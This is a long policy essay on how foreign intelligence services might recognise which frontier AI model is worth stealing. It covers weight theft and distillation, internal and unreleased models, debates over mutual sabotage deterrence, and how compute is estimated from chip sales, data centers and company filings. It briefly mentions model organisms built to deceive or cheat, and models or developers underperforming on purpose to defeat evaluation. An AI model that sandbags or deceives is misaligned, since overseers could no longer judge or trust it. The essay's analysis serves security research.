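# How foreign intelligence services could recognize the frontier AI model worth stealing

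## What an outside intelligence service needs to find out

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A few companies build them, most prominently Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States. The core of each finished model is a file of numbers, which the company keeps on computers it owns or rents. Foreign governments have reasons to want that file. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

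Much of the public writing on model theft covers how labs should store a model's weights, who should be able to read them, and how to notice a copy leaving. Before it can steal anything, a foreign service must decide which model justifies an operation. This is difficult because labs don't publish a list of the models they have, and the one the service would most want may have been used only by the lab's staff.

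### What weights are, and what a thief gets with them

Models of this kind are neural networks, which consist of simple processing units connected in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that each connection has a strength, called a weight, and that training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. When training ends, the weights hold what the model has learned.

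RAND (2024), the American research organisation, singled out the weights for protection because they are the product of everything expensive about a model: computing power, data and improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wants to reproduce the weights has to pay for all of that again. Anyone who already has them still needs the architecture (the plan of how the layers fit together), which a thief might infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word).

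Half a cent is the price of generating only a few paragraphs. A government that wants to run thousands of copies around the clock needs many advanced chips, and stealing the model file provides neither those chips nor the means to train a successor. In an essay on competition with China, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient for developing frontier models and says that democracies hold a substantial lead in it. The company has an interest in making that argument, though it is consistent with what RAND wrote about training costs.

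Stolen weights also come without know-how. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission, lists the weights separately from the algorithms, the tacit knowledge of how to train a model, and the chips. Lohn draws a comparison with the machines that print the most advanced chips. Stolen designs help, but keeping such a machine running takes decades of experience that its engineers carry in their heads. A stolen model is easier to use than a stolen machine because it runs as delivered, but it goes out of date much faster, and the thief can't necessarily build the next one.

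Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee calls hastily written, goes through the possible motives for stealing a model and finds several of them weak. Selling public access would lose money, because a thief without the developer's chips and scale could not match its prices. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, though Banerjee doubts the copy has much value if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind. Publishing the weights might suit an ideologue, but a state that did so would reveal its own theft. The stronger motives are misuse and early access. A thief can train away the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons work, or can get a model before the public does. Banerjee thinks early access is valuable if the model speeds up AI research, since a lagging country whose research suddenly went five times as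 fast could leap ahead, but may not be worth much otherwise.

That condition seems too narrow. Lohn told the commission that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently, but were growing because leading models had begun to give a tactical advantage, especially in finding software flaws. An intelligence service can use such a model immediately, even if the model does nothing for research.

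For a model already on sale, distillation is a cheaper alternative to theft. It means training one model on the outputs of another, and it requires only the ability to query the original. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six Chinese firms that have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that distillation gets around the defenses labs have built for their weights and saves the copier's scarce computing power, since the American company's machines generate the training data. A distilled copy may lack some of the original's capability, but a rival who can get much of a public model this way has less reason to risk an operation to steal its weights. Distillation does not work on a model that no outsider can query, so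 the case for theft is strongest when the model is unreleased.

### The life of a model, and who knows about it

Developers build a model in stages that often overlap, and the circle of people who know about it widens along the way.

In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples until it has picked up broad patterns. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Only people inside the lab know what the run is for and whether it is going well, which they can track by watching the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, fall. But chip suppliers, builders and power companies each see part of the effort to assemble that much hardware. Some developers also rent their machines from outside firms, which then know roughly how much computing a customer is using but not what it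 produces.

The pretrained model then goes through further training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Bengio and colleagues write that this later training needs a moderate amount of computing power and a great deal of labour, and that recent improvements have increasingly come from it and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. This makes progress harder to observe from outside, because more of it now comes from work that involves less visible construction. The outsiders most likely to notice anything are contractors who prepare data or grade answers, and each sees only a fragment of the work.

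Internal testing and use come next. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, write that companies use their best models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release. By this stage, those who know about the model may include engineers across the company and sometimes outside evaluators. Regulators also learn something, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to report periodically on catastrophic risks from internal use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want developers to disclose more, such as how an internal model's abilities differ from those of the public ones and roughly how many employees can use it. They concede that disclosing how a lab divides its computing power could alert competitors to a new pretraining run well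 before release. A foreign service can read the same disclosures. It can also notice results that no public model could have produced.

Labs give some models to selected partners before general release, or instead of it. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity organisations in April 2026. Such a model still counts as unreleased, but people outside the lab can describe what it does. They will usually know little about how the lab made it.

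The uncertainty mostly ends at general release. The developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's capabilities, risks and safety tests, and anyone can pay to try the model. Distillation becomes possible the same day. Later, a newer model replaces it and other developers' free models catch up. The old weights then lose most of their value to a thief, even though they work as well as before.

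A stolen copy of a model is worth little halfway through pretraining. Its value probably peaks when the developer has a working model in internal use and nobody else has anything like it, then declines from release onwards. Reliable public information about the model mostly appears after release, when a copy is probably already losing value.

### The case that unreleased models are an overlooked target

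Several policy writers have based an argument on that mismatch since 2025. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), by Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya in AI Frontiers, argues that a fast follower that wants to reach the leading edge would have to steal a lab's internal models as they finish training. If it waited to steal the public version, it would remain a follower. Delaney and Acharya expect the incentive to steal internal models to grow, because a company whose model can do AI research has a strong reason to keep it for itself. The most valuable systems would then also be the least visible.

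The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article by Christopher Covino and Delaney, adds military and cyber uses. It also says Chinese developers could partly get around the shortage of chips by distilling a stolen model into smaller ones that take less computing power to run. And it warns that hackers who target internal models could end up knowing more about American AI than American security officials, who might hear of a powerful model only after it is stolen. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by Acharya and Delaney, makes the general case at greater length.

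Delaney wrote or co-wrote all three, so they count as one well-developed position and not as independent confirmation. In a footnote to their later guide, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues judge that stealing an internal model is likely no easier than stealing a public one, and possibly harder. The argument is therefore about what a thief would gain, and an unreleased model may still be the worse target if it is much harder to steal.

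Lohn warned the commission against assuming that China shares the American fixation on the most capable system. According to Lohn, Chinese developers compete for wide adoption with cheap models that are good enough, while their government blocks American services, discourages purchases of American chips and worries about hidden triggers in foreign software. But China still pursues American expertise, hardware and models, and Lohn calls its incentives mixed.

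Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Mills also reported that staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, they would never generally release their best models, and outsiders could not use a release to check their guesses.

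### Why choosing is hard

Knowing that a lab has something better does not pick out a file. Anthropic told Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, that it routinely trains and tests many exploratory versions of models that it doesn't intend to release. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on lab security, sorts internal models by purpose:

- infrastructure models, which do internal work such as AI research or monitoring other models;
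- helpful-only models, which lack the usual safeguards and serve for safety tests;
- model organisms, which researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour;
- variants with more ability or fewer restrictions in fields such as cybersecurity, which may go to vetted specialists.

Several of these can descend from one parent and share most of its abilities, but they would be very different things to steal. A government that acquired a model organism by mistake would have a system built to deceive or cheat, and might not realize it for some time. According to the essay, a lab may also never evaluate some of its internal variants, in which case no document describes what they can do.

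A service can't easily avoid the choice by stealing every model. Frontier models run to terabytes, and RAND notes that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Banerjee expects labs to tighten security after a theft, so an attacker might have only "one chance", but adds that there may be many because security is hard. A service needs to be nearly sure of its choice if it has only one attempt, but not if it can return every few months.

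### Existence, capability and worth

A foreign intelligence service needs to find out whether a stronger unreleased model exists, how capable it is, and whether it is worth the cost and risk of stealing now. These questions are easily confused when weighing the evidence. A huge new data center suggests that a stronger model exists or soon will, but it is weak evidence of how good that model is. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mills describes came from an unreleased version of Claude, which shows that some model at Anthropic has great mathematical ability. The proof doesn't show whether that model is useful for cyber operations, or whether the lab has since trained a better one.

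Even a model's developer can find its capability hard to judge. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had an internal "Model 2", somewhat stronger than its best released model. It said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. An outside service has less information than the developer. Lohn concludes from the case of Mythos, which China could not try out for itself, that stealing the model may be the only way to learn what it can do. A service in that position would have to decide to steal the model before it had the evidence to justify doing so.

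How much a state gains by stealing a model depends as much on the state's own models as on the one it steals. Suppose a state's models trail the best public ones by six months, roughly Lohn's figure for China, and a lab finishes a model four months before releasing it. (The four months are invented, and the calculation assumes steady progress on both sides.) On the day the lab finishes, the model is ten months ahead of anything the state can build. Suppose the intelligence service then takes three months to judge correctly that this model matters, a delay known as the recognition lag, and obtains a copy at once. The state's own models have improved in the meantime, so the copy puts it seven months ahead of where it would otherwise be. If the service had waited for release, the state would have gained six months, with far less doubt about what it was taking and with the option of distilling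 the model instead of stealing it.

Some estimates of the stakes are much larger. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stolen weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage. That is hard to reconcile with a gap of half a year unless the stolen model also speeds up the thief's own research, so Banerjee's condition applies here too. A state would also need the chips to use such a model for research at scale. Without them, it might reasonably pass over the lab's strongest model and look for a smaller one it could run.

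## Three views on whether a rival state could pick the right model, and whether it must

Writers on AI security disagree about whether a foreign service could identify the model worth stealing. Some expect that a model important enough to shift the balance of power would be visible early, because building it takes large facilities and many people. Others doubt that anyone can judge a model without using it. A third view is that the choice hardly matters, since a state with lasting access to a lab could copy whatever the lab makes or take the methods behind it. Most of these writers were mainly discussing sabotage, treaties or company security rather than theft, so each view below combines arguments from several authors, who might not accept all of it.

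### A decisive model would be visible early

The best-known proposal that depends on early visibility comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect that no major power would let a rival become the only one with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A state that saw a rival coming close would disable the project, by cyberattack or if necessary by force, and the threat of sabotage would discourage states from racing to build superintelligence. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

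For the threat to work, each side has to know where its rival's chips and data centers are, how much computing power they provide, and what the rival's leading scientists are doing. It also has to tell a project that threatens it from one that only serves customers, or it may attack a data center that runs consumer chatbots. Above all, it must notice an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers rather than just assisting them.

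Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect much of this knowledge to come from espionage, and later from inspections if states agree to them. Physical facilities look easiest to detect, since satellites could easily observe a giant site where a government had concentrated its AI work. A recursion, in which automated researchers do AI research, would be harder to see because the same chips can serve customers one week and run those researchers the next.

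A thief has to take a particular file, which is harder than a saboteur's task of disabling a data center, since that stops every model in it and doesn't require knowing which one matters. But the timing is easier for the thief, who does better to wait until the dangerous model is ready, while a saboteur must act before then.

Jason Ross Arnold thinks the proposal expects too much of the observers. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that chips, computing power and data centers are unreliable proxies for progress, because new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data may matter just as much. An observer who watches mainly the hardware can overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence.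 They might also miss a powerful new architecture altogether.

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that competed with American models at a much lower reported cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The example is less clear than it looks, because the reported $5.6 million covered only the final training run of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. An attentive service could have found an operation of that size, but it could not have learned from the hardware how well DeepSeek was using it.

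Arnold has three further objections. Progress may come in bursts that end before a rival understands what is happening. At least a dozen American labs are developing frontier models, some at several sites, and watching them all would strain any intelligence service. Espionage is also provocative, partly because a state that spies on a rival's progress can use the same access to steal the rival's secrets. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China for now, because American labs are poorly secured and Chinese labs work inside a closed political system.

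Other critics have found the same weak point. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI, identifies as a key assumption that states can monitor progress and step in at some level early enough to prevent smarter-than-human systems. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observes that nuclear deterrence had a clear red line, a nuclear attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better algorithms and hardware, along with training spread over many sites, will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for advancing the frontier. Barnett and Scher, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), take a middle position. They think visibility is probably high now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but could change.

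In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to Arnold and others, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. But they argue that both problems come with any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least proposes ways to reduce them, such as verification and talks about where the limits lie. They also think rivals are well placed to find out what they need, because intelligence agencies don't need much excuse to spy on AI projects and security at most labs is so lax that well-resourced states can get at their information.

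David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could run its course in days or weeks, before rivals could respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give it months to years to produce superintelligence. If those projections are right, a service that heard of such a project would have time to learn more before trying to sabotage it or steal from it. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about lax security is more likely to become outdated, because it describes the labs of 2025 and labs can improve their security.

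The two sides also differ on whether there will be a decisive model to recognize. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who also wrote much of the case that unreleased models are an overlooked target, question whether either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, because the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the first to automate AI research could quickly turn a small lead into a large one. They mention theft only in passing, when they say that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

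*AI 2027* applies the idea of early visibility to theft. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published it in April 2025 as a forecast written as a story. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. In the story, the leading American lab is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026.

By then Chinese intelligence has been stealing research secrets from OpenBrain for some time and wants the weights as well. It thinks it can get them, "but perhaps only once", because OpenBrain would detect the theft and tighten its security. China's leaders can steal Agent-1, which OpenBrain has already released and which speeds up the company's work on algorithms by about 50%, or wait for a better model and risk the lab being too well defended by then.

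They are still waiting in January 2027, when OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of that work. The company decides not to release it. Only the immediate team, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and the Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years know its full capabilities. In February OpenBrain presents the model to the government. China's leaders recognize its importance and order the theft about a month after OpenBrain has the model.

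In AI 2027, a state picks the right model because it already has people who know what the lab's leaders know. The scenario assumes those people exist, so it illustrates early recognition but isn't evidence for it. Agent-2 is also easier to recognize because its value lies in speeding up research, which an insider can report in a sentence. The theft is harder to time, however, because OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost continuously and updates the weights every day, so there is never a finished version to wait for. The forecast behind the scenario's dates was pushed back by about a year and a half in July 2025, but the problem of when to steal doesn't depend on those dates.

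### Nobody can judge a model without using it

A service without such insiders has to work from what it can see. Research on arms control can help show how much it could learn that way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Part of the study covers judging how capable another country's systems are, and its answer depends on whether the system is in use outside the lab.

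If it is, they think an observer may find it relatively easy to infer roughly how capable it is by trying the system and looking at its economic effects and at how far automation has gone. Even here, they rate the feasibility as medium and allow one to three years to develop the methods. They consider it harder to assess a secret system that its developer uses only internally. For that, they suggest cyber espionage and information from people, including spies, whistleblowers, employees who let something slip, and staff whom international inspectors interview.

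Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible and think governments could set them up in under a year, but those ratings apply to states that have signed a treaty. An inspector with a right to question a lab's researchers can ask for the exact information that is missing and compare their answers. A hostile service has no such right, and its information may be old or secondhand. The study therefore supports the general claim that people are the way to learn about secret models, but it doesn't show that a foreign service would learn enough from them.

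Scher and Thiergart also expect developers to deploy powerful systems widely because of the economic benefits. If so, a service that can't judge a secret model could wait until it can try it, though it would get the model later. Mills reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, which makes that expectation less safe than it was in 2024.

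Using a model doesn't settle the matter either. Barnett and Scher list reasons why the United States would struggle to measure Chinese models even if it could test them:

- a developer, or the model itself, may underperform on purpose;
- a developer may lock a model so that it is less helpful to anyone without a password;
- nobody knows how to establish an upper limit on what a model can do;
- models may improve faster than researchers can write new tests.

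A test therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart add that examiners must first be sure they have the right model, which is a problem even between governments that have agreed to let each other inspect their models.

They don't claim that outsiders cannot judge an unreleased model. Lohn comes closer when he suggests that stealing Mythos may be the only way for China to learn what it can do. Barnett and Scher also put access before evaluation in one of the ways they list for Washington to learn about other countries' AI projects, which is to get access to the models, possibly by espionage, and then evaluate them.

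American experience with Chinese models gives the view some support. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, June 2026) called China's progress toward frontier models one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. Days earlier, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-source model, had startled people in Silicon Valley by matching models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out a many-step task on its own. They found out how good it was when it was released. But public surprise is poor evidence of what American intelligence knew, and if Arnold is right about security, a Chinese service watching American labs can expect to learn more.

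The view also requires more precision than a thief needs. A service only has to know that the model is far enough ahead of its own country's models to be worth the trouble, and a few results that no public model could have produced may be enough to show that. Picking the best of several internal versions without using them would be much harder.

### A state with lasting access need not choose

In *AI 2027*, China faces a dilemma only because it expects a single chance to steal a model. Banerjee thought an attacker might get one chance or many. A service that could return at will could copy each model as the lab finished it and test the copies at home. It would make mistakes, but after each one it would only have to wait for the next model.

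None of these authors recommends or predicts exactly that for weights, though the investor Marc Andreessen comes closest. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series on the race to build AI as capable as humans, quotes Andreessen's assumption that China had fully penetrated the American labs and was downloading their research and code every night. Research and code take up far less space than the weights of a frontier model, so even if Andreessen was right, China might not have been able to download the weights.

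Repeated copying also increases the risk of discovery. If each copy carried a one-in-four chance of exposing the operation (an invented figure), the chance of taking four models without exposure would be slightly less than one in three. A service that copied everything would run much of that risk for exploratory models that the lab had no plans for, so it would benefit from some selection even with good access.

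A better reason to think that recognition matters little is that a rival could steal know-how instead of a model. In a study done at RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight may concern how to train a model, improve it after training, or run it more cheaply. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen insight doesn't give the thief a capability to use at once, but the thief can apply it to successive generations of models and adapt it to whatever hardware is available.

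Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable, in some respects, than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers. A state that had obtained the method before its inventors published it would have had no new model to deploy, but it could have greatly improved every language model it trained from then on.

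A state that takes this route can largely ignore which internal model is strongest and when it will be ready. It also has more places to look, because a lab can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its methods are in code, documents and the heads of its staff. Some methods are simple enough to explain in a short conversation. The 20 experts in the RAND study consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat to insights, ahead of technical attacks. Dean (2025) also forecasts the security of weights and of algorithmic secrets separately in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*.

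Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already drawn the distinction in 2024, when he argued that labs needed to protect their algorithmic secrets years before they needed the same protection for weights. The labs were already working out the methods for far more capable systems, so the secrets mattered immediately. A stolen GPT-4, in his view, would do little for China without knowledge of how to make it.

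According to Aschenbrenner, stealing American labs' secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. If the labs could keep their methods secret, they might gain an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times the computing power. By comparison, export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold.

Those figures assume a long lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes a little over two years to develop, and a hundredfold one nearly four and a half. A six-month lead, roughly Lohn's figure, gives an advantage of only about 1.7 times. This calculation assumes the whole gap is one of method, and it doesn't account for a breakthrough that made a new kind of system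 possible, which is what Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect. Still, the calculation suggests that a state only six months behind would gain much less from stolen know-how than the headline figures imply.

Aschenbrenner also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. A gap of half a year is equally consistent with such leaks and with Chinese labs catching up through distillation, published research and their own engineering, so its size can't show who was right.

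Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a state needs enough chips, data and engineers to carry out a stolen training recipe, though a state without them could sell the insight or use it to fill a particular gap. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal secrets from American labs but gain little from them, because Russia has no notable AI project of its own. A finished model is worth more to such a country than the training method, so the country has to choose which model to steal.

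A capable state has to choose among insights, too. Some give an advantage for weeks and others for years, and the important ones may not look important. The state's researchers can test what its spies bring home, which is an advantage over judging a model from a distance, but each test takes time and chips.

Aschenbrenner's argument about secrets postpones the problem of recognizing the right model until the stakes are highest. The theft he fears most is of a model that can do the work of AI researchers, just before it rapidly accelerates AI progress. Even a country that had been far behind could use those weights to automate its own research, and any American lead would vanish. An intelligence service with years of accumulated know-how would still want those weights, and would need to know when they existed.

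### Where the views part

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on large computing facilities as a sign of serious projects, and Arnold agrees that intelligence services should watch them. On computing power, they disagree only about whether a saboteur can judge a project's progress from its facilities. A thief would need to learn even more from the same evidence, because a service that knows a lab has the chips to build a very strong model still doesn't know which of the lab's models that is. If *Against racing to AGI* is right about efficiency, it will also get harder to know whether a lab has enough chips to build one.

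What labs choose to reveal matters most to those who think a model's worth can only be judged by using it, because release makes that use possible. Disclosure also creates a difficulty for Hendrycks and Khoja, who want states to open their projects to verification. Verification would make a mistaken attack less likely, but it could also help a thief choose which model to steal. Barnett and Scher note that mutual sabotage requires security at the main projects to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and other non-state groups but weak enough for states to see each other's progress. A state that can see a rival's progress may also be able to steal its model.

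All three views depend on people at some point. China's spies identify Agent-2, Scher and Thiergart turn to human sources for secret systems, and the experts in the RAND study worry most about what staff may give away. But the views differ on what these people would reveal. An employee can explain a training method in full, or report that a new model exists and that colleagues are excited about it. But perhaps no employee knows how capable the model is, since Anthropic was unsure about its own Model 2. A partner who has used the model on real work could better judge its usefulness.

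How often a service must be right depends on whether it intends to steal a model or sabotage it. Arnold worries that a false alarm could lead a state to attack, and its rival to retaliate. A service that steals the wrong model wastes an operation and perhaps loses its access. One that overlooks a good model can try again if the lab releases that model. A thief can therefore act on weaker evidence than a saboteur should, unless it expects only one chance.

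A service could recognize the right model and still be too late. If a recursion takes only days or weeks, as Abecassis thinks it could, the service would have almost no time to assess anything. The months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect would give it time for several assessments. In *AI 2027*, China needs about a month, and it succeeds because it already had people and plans in place. Russia goes after Agent-2 at the same time and fails because it waited too long and had not put its effort into the right places in the years before.

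## What compute purchases and data centers reveal

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and making, buying, housing and powering them all leave traces that outsiders can find. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang relied on those traces in their deterrence proposal, while Arnold thought they revealed too little about progress. Researchers using only public material have made some progress in measuring how much computing power each lab has. A foreign service can read the same material and may also have better satellites and informants, so the researchers' results are a reasonable minimum for what it could learn.

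### Counting chips and finding buildings

A count of AI chips starts with sales. *The finances of AI*, a data collection by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an open database of AI chip sales compiled from financial reports and company disclosures. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips had risen by about 65% in a quarter, but their combined computing power had doubled because the newer ones were faster, so an observer who only counted chips would have underestimated the growth.

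Total production of AI chips is fairly well known because so few companies can make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced logic. Their paper is about enforcing AI treaties, but an intelligence service would use most of the detection methods they review.

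The chips' owners are harder to identify. Of the 20.2 million chips in the Epoch data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner, 1.12 million are attributed to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners.

A chip's owner isn't always its user, because some labs rent capacity from companies that have AI labs of their own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind used around 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents in 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other AI products. Some of the ranking of labs is more certain than the numbers, and Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI that year. A large data center doesn't necessarily serve a leading lab either, since Epoch AI's *Frontier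 labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably account for less than half of the world's AI computing power.

Finding the data centers takes longer. Epoch's researchers gather candidates from public sources and earlier studies, then confirm the details using permits, company documents and satellite images. By the time Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch had located facilities holding 15% of the world's AI chips, though it was looking only for large facilities.

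Cooling equipment is the best clue in a satellite image. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place beside a building of about 2,000 square meters. A site a tenth that size has cooling that looks like a hospital's or supermarket's, and a site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones, though four is a very small number. They acknowledge that their detection threshold rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

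Electricity provides a second check. Each H100-equivalent needs about a kilowatt, so a gigawatt site can run roughly a million of them, or more with newer, more efficient chips. But other businesses also draw a lot of power around the clock, including cryptocurrency mines. The U.S. Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

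These methods assume that nobody is trying to hide a data center. American labs mostly aren't, since they need permits, investors and customers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government did try, outsiders could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that perhaps a million chips are unaccounted for, which roughly limits the size of the largest hidden cluster. Outsiders can still measure some sites in a country as closed as China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

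### What Anthropic told investors

Company accounts can give more detail than satellite images. In October 2026 Anthropic published an S-1, the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company had committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future computing and infrastructure. Contracts worth $417 billion start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years. The rest is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

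The prospectus also lists Anthropic's suppliers. The company rents computing mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in 2026 it made deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. It uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. It also plans to lease its own data centers from partners that provide the land, power and buildings, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, may "gain insight" into its computing requirements. Staff at those companies may therefore know details of Anthropic's plans that the filing doesn't disclose.

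Anthropic's total compute commitments rose quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives $895.4 billion from an amended filing in early November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes its figure of $900.9 billion from another amendment about a week later. Neither total is a forecast of what Anthropic will use, and $213.8 billion of the earlier one is subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

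Payments due soon are a better guide. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that Anthropic expected much more capacity within a year.

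An analyst needs a rental price to convert spending into a number of chips. If an H100-equivalent rents for $2 an hour (an assumed figure), $10 billion pays for about 2.3 million of them running throughout a quarter. At $4 an hour, it pays for half as many. The real price is uncertain, and an average may mislead. Rijo attributes Anthropic's operating loss that quarter to $5 billion of short-term computing, which may have cost more per chip than capacity booked years ahead.

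### From a cluster to one model

Suppose an outsider has correctly identified a cluster of 100,000 chips and wants to know how large a model the lab is training there. The usual estimate multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip can perform at best, about 10¹⁵ for an H100 at the precision commonly used in training. Utilization is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. With 40% utilization and a run of 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, the result is:

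100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This assumes the whole cluster works on one model for all 90 days. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption while keeping the others fixed.

| Assumption changed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Less precise arithmetic doubles the peak speed | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Utilization is 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| The run lasts 60 days | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
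| The model gets half the cluster | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| The model gets a fifth of the cluster | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| The model gets a twentieth of the cluster | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

An analyst who misjudges the chips' speed, their utilization or the length of the training run can still estimate a model's training compute to within a factor of about two. The share of the cluster used for that model matters far more, and outsiders know the least about it. If the share is a fifth, the model's training compute falls below 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold some regulators use to decide which models need extra scrutiny.

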